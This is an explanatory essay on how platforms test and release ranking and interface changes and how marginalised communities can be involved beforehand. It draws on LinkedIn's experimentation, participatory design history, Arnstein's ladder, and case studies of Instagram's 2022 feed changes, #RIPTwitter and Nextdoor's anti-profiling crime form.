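# Involving marginalised communities before platforms change their ranking or interface

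## How platforms change ranking and interfaces, and where affected people can be involved

A platform update changes the ranking algorithm, interface or posting rules of an online platform, such as Instagram, Wikipedia or Nextdoor (a network for neighbours), for people who already use it. The ranking algorithm is the software that selects and orders the items a user sees. Users rarely ask for an update and often cannot keep the old version, though most get used to the new one. The people who lose the most are often members of a marginalised community, a group with less social power than others, whose needs a platform's defaults and average measurements tend to miss. They can lose an audience, a habit that kept harassers away, or a page layout that worked with a screen reader.

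Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, have methods for involving affected people before an update goes live. Many come from participatory design, a tradition in which the people who will live with a system share in decisions about it. Timing matters because an update gets harder to change with every step towards release.

### The usual life of an update

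*Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025) describes how companies normally develop recommender systems, the software that picks posts, songs or products for each user. Interface changes go through much the same steps.

A change to ranking or the interface starts when someone at the company spots an opportunity, perhaps from a user study, marketing or a new regulation, and sets a goal of raising a particular metric. Affected people are seldom involved at this stage, although they could change nearly everything, including whether the update should exist and what would count as success.

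Engineers next build a prototype and try several versions on stored data, and sometimes a small group of users tries one. According to Ekstrand and colleagues, outsiders could still decide at this stage which items qualify for recommendation, which come first, where they appear on the page, what data the system uses, and who may opt out. Changes are easy to make because nobody depends on the new version yet. However, the stored data records behaviour under the old system, so it contains little about the people that system drove away.

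Then the company runs an A/B test, an experiment that shows two versions to randomly chosen users and compares their average behaviour. Users take part by supplying data, usually without knowing it. The design is mostly settled by this stage, but the company still has to decide which measures to watch, which groups to look at separately, and how large a loss should stop the release. Affected people could help set these rules if the company asks them before the results come in.

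In practice, the A/B test is one stage of a gradual release. *SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) reported that LinkedIn ran over 5,000 experiments a year and that a new feature took an average of four steps, of about six days each, to get from a small share of users to everybody. At the first few percent, engineers check whether the feature is causing damage. The comparison is most precise at 50%, because the variance of the measured difference is proportional to 1/(q(1−q)), where q is the share of users with the new version, and this is smallest when q is one half. LinkedIn advises teams to stay at 50% for at least a week. Any steps between 50% and 100% are for checking that the servers can carry the load.

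Xu and colleagues hold that no concerns about effects on users should remain after the 50% stage. *Quantifying the Value of Iterative Experimentation* (2021), which models staged releases, likewise allows changes to a feature only in the early steps and none after 50%. This limit may serve to simplify the model as much as to reflect a company rule. Either way, if a community first hears of an update when three quarters of users have it, it is late to ask for changes.

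After full release, affected people can ask for repairs, a setting that turns the change off, or a rollback, which withdraws the update. All of these cost more than changing a prototype. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess some changes in advance, but companies decide most of the process above themselves.

### How an average hides a loss

Suppose that an update changes how many people see each user's posts (their reach). For 3% of users reach falls by 20%. For the other 97% it rises by 1.5%. If everyone started with the same reach, the average changes by

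0.03 × (−20%) + 0.97 × (+1.5%) = −0.6% + 1.455% ≈ +0.86%.

The team sees a gain and releases the update. The calculation is correct, and a bigger sample would only confirm the result. The problem is worse if the 3% had little reach to begin with, because their losses then lower the average less. If they had held only 1% of the total, the average would have risen by about 1.3%.

The obvious remedy is to break the results down by group. To do this, the platform has to think of the group, know who belongs to it, and have enough members in the test. On a platform with a million users, a 1% rollout step gives the new version to about 300 members of a group that makes up 3% of the total. Other things being equal, the margin of error for that group is nearly six times as wide as for the whole sample. The platform might still notice a 20% loss in the group but could easily miss a 3% loss.

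Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness through Experimentation*, described a check at LinkedIn that needs no list of groups. They borrowed the Atkinson index, which economists use to compare the inequality of incomes. For amounts x and a parameter ε other than 1, the index is

A = 1 − (mean of x^(1−ε))^(1/(1−ε)) ÷ (mean of x).

The index is zero when everyone has the same amount and rises with inequality, and ε represents how much the decision-maker minds inequality. If a feature raises the index by 0.01, a decision-maker with that ε would rather give up 1% of the total than release it. Saint-Jacques and colleagues applied this to thousands of experiments and found that updates with no effect on the average often did affect some users, and that the teams responsible often had not intended this. Each month a core team picks the experiments with the largest effects on inequality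 and discusses them with the employees who ran them. *Representation-Aware Experimentation* (2022), also from LinkedIn, describes how to detect differences between groups automatically. By then the company ran hundreds of A/B tests a day.

These checks are better than an average alone, but they would not protect the 3% in the example. If everyone starts equal and ε is 0.5, the update raises the index from zero to about 0.0004. That is equivalent to losing 0.04% of total reach, while the update gains 0.86%, so a manager who followed the index would still go ahead. The index also doesn't depend on who people are. If the 3% had more reach than average beforehand, their loss would count as a step towards equality.

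Updates that affect the people who post are also hard to test because posts with the new treatment compete for the same viewers as posts without it. One group's gains come partly from the other's losses, so the measured difference is not what a full release would produce. *The Price of Isolation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines a drawback of the standard remedy, which is to split both creators and viewers into separate markets. On a short-video platform, the researchers gave every user the same ranking policy but cut the share of creators available to a viewer from 70% to 10%. The time people spent watching new, unfamiliar content fell by 12.3%. Small communities with few creators would presumably be affected most, though Shen and colleagues did not measure that. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) adds that a test on a small share of users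 can give a misleading estimate of a full release's effects because most users remain on the old system during the test.

With better statistics, platforms can detect that some people are worse off, but they cannot learn from the statistics what the loss means to those people or what they would accept instead.

### From Norwegian factories to platform workshops

In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union decided to start a project on the computers that employers were bringing into its members' workplaces. The project ran from 1971 to 1973, and the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard worked on it with union leaders and members. In *Participatory Design*, Kuhn and Winograd credit this collaboration with leading to a national agreement on the unions' right to take part in decisions about new workplace technology. The project also produced textbooks, training courses and local agreements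 with employers.

*Participatory Design that Matters* (Bødker and Kyng, 2018) describes a factory project that showed a new production planning system would inevitably lead to more overtime. The terminals on the shop floor accepted data from workers but gave them no information back. Testing whether the buttons were easy to find would not have revealed these objections to the system's purpose.

Swedish and Danish projects followed, and then UTOPIA (1981–84), in which researchers and the Nordic Graphical Union designed technology for newspaper production. Written specifications proved too abstract for the printers, so the designers built mock-ups, using paper boxes to represent a mouse and a laser printer. The printers used these to demonstrate how they worked. The company that was to sell the system ran short of capital and the product never reached the market, but mock-ups became a standard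 method.

In *User Participation and Democracy*, Bjerknes and Bratteteig (1995) could find little sign that the agreements resulting from UTOPIA reflected the interests of newspaper typists, mostly women, who keyed in what journalists had written. The new technology might have let the typists take over some of the printers' tasks, but the project's partner was the printers' union. Rivalry may have influenced this criticism, since UTOPIA belonged to a line of research neighbouring their own. Still, the problem is general, because a group that is weak in relation to an employer or a platform can be strong in relation to people who are not involved.

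Bjerknes and Bratteteig give the three usual reasons for involving users: it improves the knowledge that goes into the system, it gives people realistic expectations and lowers resistance, and people have a right to take part in decisions about their own work. They trace the list to a 1977 publication, so the hope of lowering resistance is nearly as old as the tradition. The third reason would hold even if involving users did not lower resistance. They also distinguish participation, which means taking part in design activities, from influence, which means having power over design decisions, and a person can participate a great deal without having any influence.

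Participatory design gives people more control than consultation or ordinary user research does. In consultation, a platform asks people for their views but keeps the decision. In ordinary user research, the company chooses the questions and studies people to build something that suits them. *A Critical Evaluation of User Participation Research* (Mao and Markus, 2004) compares the approaches by who is in control. In traditional development, analysts lead and users react, while in participatory design the two sides are equal partners with joint responsibility. If people in a workshop say an update should not happen, a user researcher records that as a finding, but under participatory design it has to count in the decision.

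According to Bødker and Kyng, unions grew weaker and the political side of participatory design faded, while its techniques remained in use. Many projects now use the word "co-design" for sessions where designers and affected people work on a design together, whether or not the affected people have a share in the final decision.

### Arnstein's ladder

*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks forms of participation on eight rungs, according to how much power citizens have over the result. Sherry Arnstein called the lowest two rungs non-participation, the next three tokenism and the top three citizen power. She drew on what she had seen while advising the United States government on citizen participation in Model Cities, a federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods.

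The examples in the table all concern one imaginary video app that plans to rank videos with clear speech higher, which would push down videos in sign language.

| Rung | Group | What the app's company might do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation | It appoints a deaf advisory council, briefs the members, and prints their names in the launch announcement. |
| 2. Therapy | Non-participation | It offers deaf creators a course on making videos that suit the new ranking. |
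| 3. Informing | Tokenism | It explains the change in a blog post a week before release and provides no way to reply. |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | It runs a survey and two listening sessions, then decides alone. |
| 5. Placation | Tokenism | It gives two hand-picked deaf creators seats on a launch committee where nine employees can outvote them. |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | It agrees with an association of deaf creators that a joint board must approve the change, and that neither side can alter this rule alone. |
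| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | It gives the association a majority on the board that decides how the app ranks signed videos. |
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | It hands over the feed for signed videos, with its budget and ranking algorithm, for deaf users to run. |

Arnstein saw some value in the lower rungs of her ladder. In Denver, planners had assumed that poor residents needed shopping lessons because local storekeepers overcharged them. The residents explained that these storekeepers also gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques, so the programme replaced the lessons with new credit institutions. Consultation changed the plan in this case, but she objected that nothing obliged anyone to listen. She also noticed how much people's answers depend on what they think they can ask for. Surveys kept finding that poor mothers wanted small playgrounds most, but most of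 the mothers did not know what else was possible. They might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance might be available. Similarly, when a platform asks users to choose between two button layouts, their answers do not show what they would ask for if they knew of other options.

The upper rungs of Arnstein's ladder require money and organisation. In her account, partnership works best when the citizens' leaders answer to an organised community, are paid for their time, and can hire and fire their own technical experts. Authorities seldom offer partnership voluntarily. About fifteen of the first seventy-five Model Cities reached a significant degree of power-sharing, and in all but one of these, angry citizens had forced the negotiations.

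She acknowledged that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc, and that in practice there might be 150 rungs with less distinct boundaries. The ladder also ranks only power. A high rung does not guarantee a good update, nor does it settle who within a community holds the power, which was the typists' problem in UTOPIA.

### Why participation might help, and whom

Whatever level of participation a platform offers, only a tiny fraction of its users can take part. Markus and Mao (2004), in *Participation in Development and Implementation*, mention a company whose new business software affected 5,700 people, of whom at most 200 sat on the team that configured it. At that rate, a platform with 100 million users would need 3.5 million participants. Any effect on resistance therefore depends mostly on people who were not involved. Markus and Mao found three explanations in the research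 for why participation works, each with a gap around how it affects those people.

The first is buy-in. People who help to make a system feel that it is partly theirs, so they accept and use it. This assumes that they had some influence on the result, which is why experimenters distinguish instrumental voice, a say that can change the outcome, from non-instrumental voice, a chance to speak that cannot change it. Buy-in alone gives no reason to expect that people who did not take part will accept the system. For that, something else has to happen, such as participants going back to their community and arguing for the update. If the community does not know or trust them, the effect should be limited to the participants.

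The second explanation is that participation improves the system's quality, because participants tell developers things the developers did not know. Uninvolved users should benefit too, even if they never learn that anyone took part, since they get the same update. But this holds only if the participants' needs resemble those of uninvolved users and the developers act on what they heard. On Markus and Mao's reading of the case studies, developers often fail to do so.

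The third explanation is that developers and users come to deal with each other better, or sometimes worse, which Markus and Mao call emergent interactions. Good relations make users more likely to speak frankly and developers more likely to act on what they hear. But a close-knit group may also grow fond of a design that serves nobody else. Under this explanation, uninvolved users can expect the least benefit, unless the developers apply what they have learned to the next update.

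Markus and Mao offer their practical conclusions as propositions to test. They propose that who takes part matters more than how many do, and that success is more likely when participants come from a larger share of the affected groups. Rich participation, such as months of work with a prototype, should do more than a questionnaire, though a questionnaire is better than nothing for people developers cannot otherwise reach. Helping to design a system should mainly affect its quality, while helping to prepare its introduction should mainly affect whether people accept it. They regard participation as neither necessary nor sufficient for success.

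Ekstrand and colleagues hypothesise that people will trust a recommender system more if they "or their communities" had a meaningful say in creating it. If they are right, the buy-in explanation could extend to people who did not take part, who might accept an update because someone else did. They would still need to hear about that participation and believe it was genuine.

### What counts as resistance

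Resistance is what users do against an update. It takes several forms, and each leaves different evidence:

- Protest shows up in critical posts, petition signatures and complaints to the platform.
- Workarounds include browser extensions that bring back the old layout, altered spellings that avoid a filter, and heavy use of any setting that switches the change off.
- Leaving means deleted accounts, but also fewer visits and fewer posts in the following months.
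- Demands for reversal can be counted directly, along with whether a rollback follows.

Dislike alone is an attitude. So is perceived procedural fairness, which is how fair people think the decision-making process was, regardless of whether they like the result. Surveys can measure both, and either may change while behaviour stays the same.

Some resistance is hard to recognise. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) models majority users who deliberately overrate an item that a minority likes, so that the recommender system learns to serve the minority better. The paper treats such campaigns as resistance or protest, but in the platform's records they would look like ordinary ratings. Resistance of this kind can benefit other users, and suppressing it does not necessarily solve a problem.

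Counts mislead in other ways. A community of a few thousand people cannot produce many complaints, however badly an update treats them, so rates within the group are more informative than totals. People who dislike an update may stay because their friends or customers are on the platform. Xu and colleagues note that reactions to drastic interface changes, good or bad, often die down with time. A fall in complaints could equally mean that users have come to like the update, given up, or left.

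Companies already have a tool that would help them measure how an update affects marginalised communities. Xu and colleagues describe long-term holdout groups, in which a small share of users, say 5%, keeps the old version, usually for more than a month. If members of a marginalised community leave faster with the new version than with the old one, the update is probably the cause. However, a holdout doesn't measure the effect of involving people in the update. That would require giving some users a version developed with community involvement and comparable users a version developed without it, which an ordinary release doesn't do.

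## Instagram's 2022 feed changes: resistance to an update made without consultation

From May 2022 Instagram gradually changed its main feed to show users more videos from accounts they did not follow and less from people they did. Its owner, Meta, was promoting Instagram's short videos, called Reels, to compete with TikTok. Users protested, and on 28 July Instagram announced it would withdraw part of the update. Activists, artists and women of colour had their own reasons to object, but there is little sign that these reasons influenced the rollback.

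### What Instagram changed and what it withdrew

In Platformer's interview *Instagram walks back its changes*, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, distinguished four of the complaints behind the protest. Some people disliked a new design that filled the whole screen with a photo or video. Some disliked the growth of video in general, and others disliked the recommended posts from strangers. Still others were unhappy with how few people saw their posts, and blamed whichever change seemed the most likely cause.

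The full-screen design was a test. Mosseri said on 26 July that it had reached "a few percent" of people and was "not yet good" (PetaPixel, *Instagram Head Doubles Down on Video Amid Growing Backlash*, 2022). Instagram had more than a billion users, so a few percent meant tens of millions.

Recommended posts affected many more people. On 27 July Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that they made up about 15% of people's Facebook feeds and a higher share of their Instagram feeds. He expected the Facebook share to reach about 30% by the end of 2023. Leaving advertisements aside, that rise would cut the share left for accounts that people chose to follow from 85% to 70%. Users would have to look at about 21% more posts (0.85 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 1.21) for those accounts to keep the same number of views.

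Instagram announced its retreat the next day. It treated each part of the update differently, and the differences roughly follow what Mosseri told Platformer about usage:

| Part of the update | What Mosseri said about it | What Instagram did |
|---|---|---|
| Full-screen design | People were frustrated and the usage data was poor. | It ended the test over one to two weeks. |
| Recommended posts | Too few of them delighted people. | It reduced them temporarily, by an amount Mosseri would not give. |
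| More video | People were sharing and watching more of it, and had been for years. | It kept the policy. |

Mosseri went further six months later, in a question-and-answer session in January 2023. He said that Instagram had pushed its ranking too far and shown too many videos and too few photos (PetaPixel, *Instagram Head Admits the Platform ‘Overfocused’ on Video Last Year*, 2023). He told photographers, who had been among the loudest critics, that the company had since restored the balance.

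### Who forced the rollback

A petition to "Make Instagram Instagram Again" collected 331,922 signatures, according to Tubefilter's *Instagram’s head admits that the app “overfocused” on videos during 2022* (2023). Kylie Jenner and Kim Kardashian shared the slogan on 25 July. Jenner alone had 360 million followers, and Fortune (2022) treated the video Mosseri posted the next day as a reply to her.

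Mosseri told Platformer that he had recorded the video before he saw the sisters' posts, because the slogan was already spreading on Instagram. So the celebrities did not prompt the video, though they may well have influenced the withdrawal two days later. Mosseri explained the withdrawal by saying that the complaints about the full-screen design agreed with the usage data. A company has an obvious motive to credit its data rather than a celebrity, but his explanation fits what Instagram kept and what it dropped. It also fits Facebook's earlier decision to keep News Feed, which met fierce protest when it was introduced. Casey Newton, who interviewed Mosseri, recalled that the company kept it because people were spending much more time on the site.

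If this is how Meta decides, a marginalised community is in a weak position. Its members are too few to move the average usage figures, so their protest succeeds only if the majority happens to dislike the same thing. Mosseri spoke to Platformer about large creators, small creators and people who prefer photos, but not about activists or women of colour.

### People who depended on still images

De (2023) writes in *Instagram versus Women of Color* that women of colour use Instagram to organise protests, share information, support one another and make professional contacts, much of it through photos and infographics. After the update, the ranking algorithm favoured video from unknown accounts, so followers could miss an important post unless its author had turned it into a reel. De writes that women of colour saw this as suppression of their content. De adds that recommendations introduce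 people to communities they might join, so a change in ranking can keep a community from growing.

De's paper is a research proposal with no results. De planned to interview women of colour about how they felt, which design changes would help them, and how Instagram could introduce future updates without such resistance. De also planned to analyse fifty randomly chosen posts for each of several hashtags, including #brownwomen and #womenofcolorentrepreneurs. The proposal starts from the claim that women of colour were especially resistant to the update, but the evidence for this is thin. De cites a Guardian article from August 2020, almost two years before the update, about the alleged censorship of a Black model's photo. The study could have explained why women of colour objected, but without a comparison group it could not have shown whether they lost more reach than other people who posted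 photos.

Pennsylvania State University lists a later project by De, *Platform Discourses and User Experiences*, under summer 2026. It compares marginalised users' experiences with what platforms tell the public, and argues that these users adapt features to their own needs, but updates then restrict those uses, hide them or turn them to the platform's advantage. This supports De's general concern, though the project covers marginalised users broadly and does not test how the 2022 feed affected women of colour.

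The most specific accounts come from interviews in VICE's *Why Artists and Activists are Abandoning Instagram*. Eliza Hatch runs Cheer Up Luv, a series of photographs of people with their stories of sexual harassment. She said her Reels reached 20 times as many people as her still images, and the change had made the original format nearly redundant. She started making videos, but worried that this put her at the centre of a project about other people. Santiago Franco Schicke, a trans photographer at the beginning of their transition, did not want to appear on camera yet and also has body dysmorphic disorder, which makes filming very hard. They were slowly leaving Instagram for their own website. Sara Tasker, who advises people on using Instagram, said small businesses also had to choose between moving to video and being seen by fewer people.

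These accounts explain the harm better than they measure it. Hatch's figure compares two formats at one moment, and part of the gap could come from strangers who would not have seen her photographs under the old ranking either. Erika Gajda, who posts screenshots of dating-app conversations, said only 20,000 people saw some of her posts, although she had more than 160,000 followers. But she was comparing 2022 with 2018, and she also believed Instagram was hiding her account for alleged rule violations. Mosseri thought users who blame a particular change for lost reach are usually wrong. Outsiders cannot check this because only Instagram has the data.

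Even so, Franco Schicke's objection does not depend on any estimate of reach. A ranking that rewards video gives an advantage to people who can safely show their face. Instagram would not find this in its posting records, where someone who is afraid to appear on camera looks the same as someone who has lost interest in posting.

### The demotion of reshared posts in 2021

A year earlier, Instagram had reversed a different ranking rule after activists protested. In Stories, where posts disappear after 24 hours, Instagram ranked stories that people had made themselves above stories that reshared a post from someone's feed. PetaPixel explained in *Instagram Alters Algorithm After Pro-Palestine Censorship Accusation* (2021) that Instagram did this because users had said they cared more about original stories from close friends.

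Instagram did have feedback from users, which may have been accurate for most of them. But activists and community organisers use resharing to spread news beyond the people who first posted it. During the fighting in Gaza in May 2021, people reshared many pro-Palestinian posts. BBC's *Gaza conflict* notes that these posts would have received less prominence than original stories. Many users concluded that Instagram was censoring them. *Instagram making changes to its algorithm after it was accused of censoring* (Lyons, 2021) reports that a group of employees also made repeated appeals inside the company, mainly about posts that automated moderation had removed.

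At the end of May, Instagram said that the rule had a "bigger impact than expected" and that it would move to equal weighting over time. A spokesperson quoted by Dazed denied any intention to suppress a point of view, saying the rule applied to every reshared post regardless of subject. The denial is plausible, but treating all reshared posts equally still put a heavier burden on the people who reshared most. Surveying people on whether they prefer their friends' own stories will not reveal this burden, because the question leaves out the purpose of resharing.

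In *Centering Community Voices* (2023), Nadah Feteih and Elodie Vialle use the case to argue that a platform should consult the people a ranking change will affect before the change goes live, starting while the company is still forming the idea. Feteih had worked as a software engineer at large American technology companies, and Vialle is a journalist who works with civil society groups. They also doubt that a line of communication is enough. Meta already had a Trusted Partner programme through which non-profits could report harm, but many of them, often short of money, spent time on reports that got no timely or useful answer.

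### Folk theories and the #RIPTwitter protest

The belief that Instagram was censoring Palestinians was a folk theory, a user's own working explanation of how an algorithm behaves. Users were right that the posts were reaching fewer people, though according to Instagram they were wrong about the company's motive.

In *Algorithms ruin everything* (2017), DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz studied folk theories in an earlier protest. On 5 February 2016, BuzzFeed News reported that Twitter would soon order tweets by relevance to each user instead of showing the newest first. People protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. The report overstated the change. According to Don (2016), on the website Know Your Meme, Twitter released the new timeline later that month as an option and kept the old order for everyone else.

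DeVito and colleagues collected the English-language tweets from the five days of the protest. Excluding retweets, there were 102,827 tweets from 71,171 accounts. Assistants classified 10,050 by hand, and the researchers used these to train software that classified the rest. In the hand-classified set, 68% of tweets were negative and fewer than 1% were positive. Among tweets that expressed a reaction, 31% were angry without giving a reason. About 13% named something specific that the change would spoil, often the ability to follow sport or breaking news as it happened. Another 4% complained that Twitter was ignoring what users had asked for, such as better protection from abuse.

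Only 23% of the hand-classified tweets contained a folk theory. The researchers found six, and divided them into abstract theories, which treat the algorithm as an outside force, and operational theories, which include some idea of how it chooses:

| Folk theory | Type | What the user supposed | Share of tweets with a theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | Abstract | The algorithm will do something to the timeline, probably bad. | 33.5% |
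| Opposition | Abstract | It will be the opposite of the present order by time. | 30.7% |
| Comparison | Abstract | It will work as Facebook's does. | 4.9% |
| Popularity | Operational | It will favour popular tweets and accounts. | 11.6% |
| Platform-directed | Operational | It will show what Twitter wants people to see. | 11.5% |
| Relevance | Operational | It will guess what each user wants from their behaviour. | 7.8% |

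(The paper prints 20.7% for the opposition theory, but its own count of 713 tweets out of 2,321 gives 30.7%.)

People who named a specific use of Twitter that was under threat offered detailed, operational theories more often than chance would predict. Among tweets that accused Twitter of wanting money and gave a theory, 69% contained the theory that the platform would decide what people saw. Among merely angry tweets with a theory, 47% contained the generic one. DeVito and colleagues think that folk theories shape how people react to a change. For example, somebody who expects the algorithm to favour popular accounts has a reason to fear that nobody will see small ones. But the researchers accept that people may instead dislike the change first and then find a theory to justify the dislike.

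Another limit of the study is that DeVito and colleagues did not sort the tweets by social group, so it cannot show whether marginalised users feared different things from everyone else. For *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms* (2021), DeVito later worked with LGBTQ+ users who had strong concerns about how they appeared online. These users relied on folk theories to decide how to present themselves, and had to revise those theories whenever a platform changed. A wrong guess is likely to do more harm to somebody who is open about their identity with some people and not with others. Folk theories also guide workarounds. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) gives the example of gay men on the Chinese dating app Blued, who adjust the data they provide to change whom the app matches them with.

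DeVito and colleagues' findings suggest several design lessons, although they did not test any of them. A company should find out what people use the existing order for before replacing it, since the clearest objections concerned particular uses. It should also explain how the new ranking would choose posts before asking for opinions, because people who know only that "an algorithm" is coming can say little that a designer could act on. Vague anger should not be dismissed either. Some users valued Twitter as a community or a safe place to express themselves but could not say which feature made it so. They might find it easier to react to a mock-up of their own feed under the new ranking, much as the printers in UTOPIA could show designers how they worked once they had something to handle.

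### What earlier involvement could have changed

Mosseri said Instagram had tested the changes on a small share of users and responded to criticism online, but he did not mention discussing them with affected communities beforehand. He concluded that Instagram should explain changes before making them, so as not to surprise people. Explaining changes in advance is "informing", the third rung of Arnstein's ladder. It would have given Franco Schicke more time to prepare for a feed that favoured video, but no way to influence it.

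If Instagram had talked to a few dozen organisers, artists and small traders at the prototype stage, it could probably have uncovered most of what came out in the summer of 2022. They could have told Instagram that some people cannot safely appear in a video, and that a follower who misses an infographic about a protest may miss the protest. They could also have separated the four complaints that Mosseri was still trying to untangle in July. Instagram could then have tested other versions, such as one that guaranteed followers' posts a minimum share of the feed, or one that ranked infographics against each other instead of against videos. It could also have decided in advance to look at results for accounts that post only still images, which it can identify without asking anyone about race or gender.

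Participants would not all have wanted the same thing. Recommendations can bring an unknown artist or shop its first audience, and Mosseri said Instagram had served new talent badly. Strangers who see a trader's post may become customers, but an activist who already attracts abuse may prefer to reach only followers.

Involving marginalised communities would hardly have stopped Instagram's move to video. In July 2022 TikTok was the most downloaded app in the world, and Meta had just reported its first fall in quarterly revenue. Apple's new limits on tracking had cost Meta's advertising business about $10 billion, and time spent on Reels had grown by 30% in a quarter. While the protest was still going on, Morris (2022) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg ignores objections, says Instagram will show twice as much A.I.-recommended* that Instagram planned to double recommendations. Mosseri argued that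 resisting video would shrink Instagram and reduce the average creator's reach. He may have been right about the average creator, but one who cannot make videos could lose reach either way.

The way Instagram moved to video was much more open to change than the move itself. Within six months of the protest, the company had dropped the full-screen design, temporarily cut recommendations and given photos more weight in the ranking, while keeping Reels. It could have made these concessions before the release, when they would have been easier to make. Frances Corry, a researcher on platform closures, told VICE that platforms expect some grumbling over any change and expect it to pass, and that users who have built up a network of followers have little incentive to leave. This may explain why Instagram did not look for concessions earlier.

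## Nextdoor's 2016 posting form: a redesign shaped by a local campaign against racial profiling

Unlike Instagram's critics, who objected to an update they had already received, the Oakland, California, group Neighbors for Racial Justice wanted a change that Nextdoor had no plans to make. Nextdoor gives each neighbourhood a private forum, and in the Crime and Safety section some members posted warnings about Black people who were only walking, driving or visiting friends. This is racial profiling, which means suspecting people because of their race rather than anything they have done. Between October 2015 and August 2016, the group helped bring about a new form that stops users from publishing some of these warnings.

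### The campaign and the company's response

An early press report, Splinter's *Nextdoor, the social network for neighbors*, first appeared on the news site Fusion in March 2015. It described a party in East Oakland whose host, Meredith Ahlberg, had accidentally given two friends the wrong address. While they looked for the house, neighbours on Nextdoor called them "sketchy", and one suggested the police should know. Nextdoor's spokesperson, Kelsey Grady, told the reporter that people who share crime information typically mean well. The company left moderation to its users and stepped in when someone flagged a post.

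On 7 October the East Bay Express, a local newspaper, ran a cover story about many similar cases. Nextdoor's chief executive, Nirav Tolia, responded eight days later by promising reminders about the site's ban on profiling and help from conflict-resolution experts (East Bay Express, *Nextdoor CEO Responds to Racial Profiling Controversy, Announces Changes to Site*, 2015). Around the same time, an Oakland family started a petition asking the city and its police to stop posting on Nextdoor until the company fixed the design (Epstein, *Oakland Petition*, 2015).

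Later that month Tolia and three colleagues met five members of Neighbors for Racial Justice, some of whom had experienced profiling in their own neighbourhoods. East Bay Express' *Nextdoor.com Executives Meet With Oakland Activists, Discuss Efforts to Combat Racial Profiling* lists the group's proposals, including a sample form brought by one member, Shikira Porter. The form asked users to describe the criminal behaviour and give a wide range of physical details. Tolia said he would seriously consider something like it.

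The group also took its complaints to the city council. MPR News' *Social network Nextdoor moves to block racial profiling online* quotes council member Desley Brooks, who suggested at a December hearing that Oakland forbid its employees to post on Nextdoor unless the company acted. The threat was serious because Nextdoor recruited police forces and city agencies to attract users and had more than 1,600 as partners. Vice mayor Annie Campbell Washington recalled that the Nextdoor employees in the discussions did not want to change the product fundamentally until Tolia stepped in.

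In January 2016 Nextdoor publicly committed to ending racial profiling on the site. In April, *Improvements to How Our Members Post about Crime and Safety* (Tolia, 2016) introduced the first test form, for the San Francisco Bay Area and Baltimore. Two weeks later, *Continued improvements to how our members post about crime and safety* (Tolia, 2016) added a second version that showed its questions one at a time. In August Nextdoor released the most effective combination to all 110,000 of its US neighbourhoods.

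### How the form works

The old page had a subject line and an empty text box. The new process has four steps:

1. The user chooses whether to report a crime, a suspicious activity or something else.
2. The user describes what happened before describing anyone involved. A prompt asks whether the behaviour would still seem suspicious without the person's race or ethnicity.
3. If the user gives the person's race, the form requires at least two other physical details, such as hairstyle or shoes.
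4. Software searches the text for racially charged terms and checks its length. If the description is too short or a required detail is missing, the user has to revise the post and cannot publish it until then.

Tolia's example of a post that fails is "a dark-skinned man is breaking into a car". It reports a crime, but it would make every dark-skinned man in the neighbourhood a possible suspect.

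The rule about details would not have stopped the warning about Ahlberg's guests. It described one of them as a thin, youngish African American man with a black beanie, tan shoes and a gold chain, far more detail than the form requires. Only the questions about behaviour might have helped, but they depend on the writer's willingness to reconsider, because software can count details much more easily than it can judge whether "lingering" is suspicious.

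### Whose ideas Nextdoor used

Tolia credited Neighbors for Racial Justice with the idea of replacing the text box with something like a police questionnaire. BuzzFeed News' *Nextdoor Rolls Out Product Fix It Hopes Will Stem Racial Profiling* adds that the group suggested some of the wording, including the question about taking race out of the equation. Its other proposals had mixed success:

| What the group proposed in October 2015 | What Nextdoor did |
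|---|---|
| Warn users about profiling before they post | It added a warning screen that nobody could skip. |
| Require a form for crime posts | It tested forms from April 2016 and released one in August. |
| Ban vague descriptions such as "young Black man" | It blocked them until the user added details. |
| Ban code words such as "AA" for African American | It searched posts for hundreds of terms and asked for more information. |
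| Allow warnings only about illegal acts, not suspicions | It kept a category for suspicious activity, with added questions. |
| Train the volunteer moderators | It gave them some extra training in 2016 and launched a full course in 2021. |
| Hire social justice experts | It hired a civil rights lawyer and a former federal race-relations official. |

The company built the text-checking software, designed the one-question-at-a-time version and ran the tests. Tolia also brought an idea of his own to the October meeting, a button for flagging a post as racial profiling.

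The academic adviser was Jennifer Eberhardt, a Stanford University psychologist who studies racial bias. In *Biased*, Eberhardt (2019) explains that people are most likely to act on bias when they are afraid and moving fast, so it helps to slow them down. This gave Nextdoor a reason to require extra steps, which software companies normally try to remove. Eberhardt describes a checklist with instructions to focus on behaviour, describe the person fully and not assume guilt from race. By mid-October 2015, Neighbors for Racial Justice had already written similar guidelines for crime posts, with race secondary to details like tattoos and shoes. Eberhardt also began working with the company in 2015, so it is hard to say whether she or the group first persuaded it of each idea.

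Nextdoor changed whom it credited for the redesign. In its 2016 release statement, the company called the process a joint creation with Neighbors for Racial Justice, 100 Black Men (a civic organisation), police departments and Oakland officials. Its later summary of its work before 2020 credits Eberhardt and does not mention Neighbors for Racial Justice.

### What the test figures mean

Shortly before the release, Nextdoor told NPR that racial profiling posts had fallen by roughly 50%. At the release, it reported a 75% drop. The 75% figure applies to the most effective combination of forms, which may explain some of the difference.

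Splinter's *How Nextdoor reduced racist posts by 75%* describes how Nextdoor tested six versions of the form in a set of neighbourhoods while a control group kept the old page. Employees collected every published Crime and Safety post containing any of several hundred terms for race, and had thousands of posts by the end of the summer. Raters from inside and outside the company scored each post from 1 (not profiling) to 4 (definitely profiling), without knowing which version its author had used. The 75% reduction is therefore the difference between users of the new form and users of the old page over the same months.

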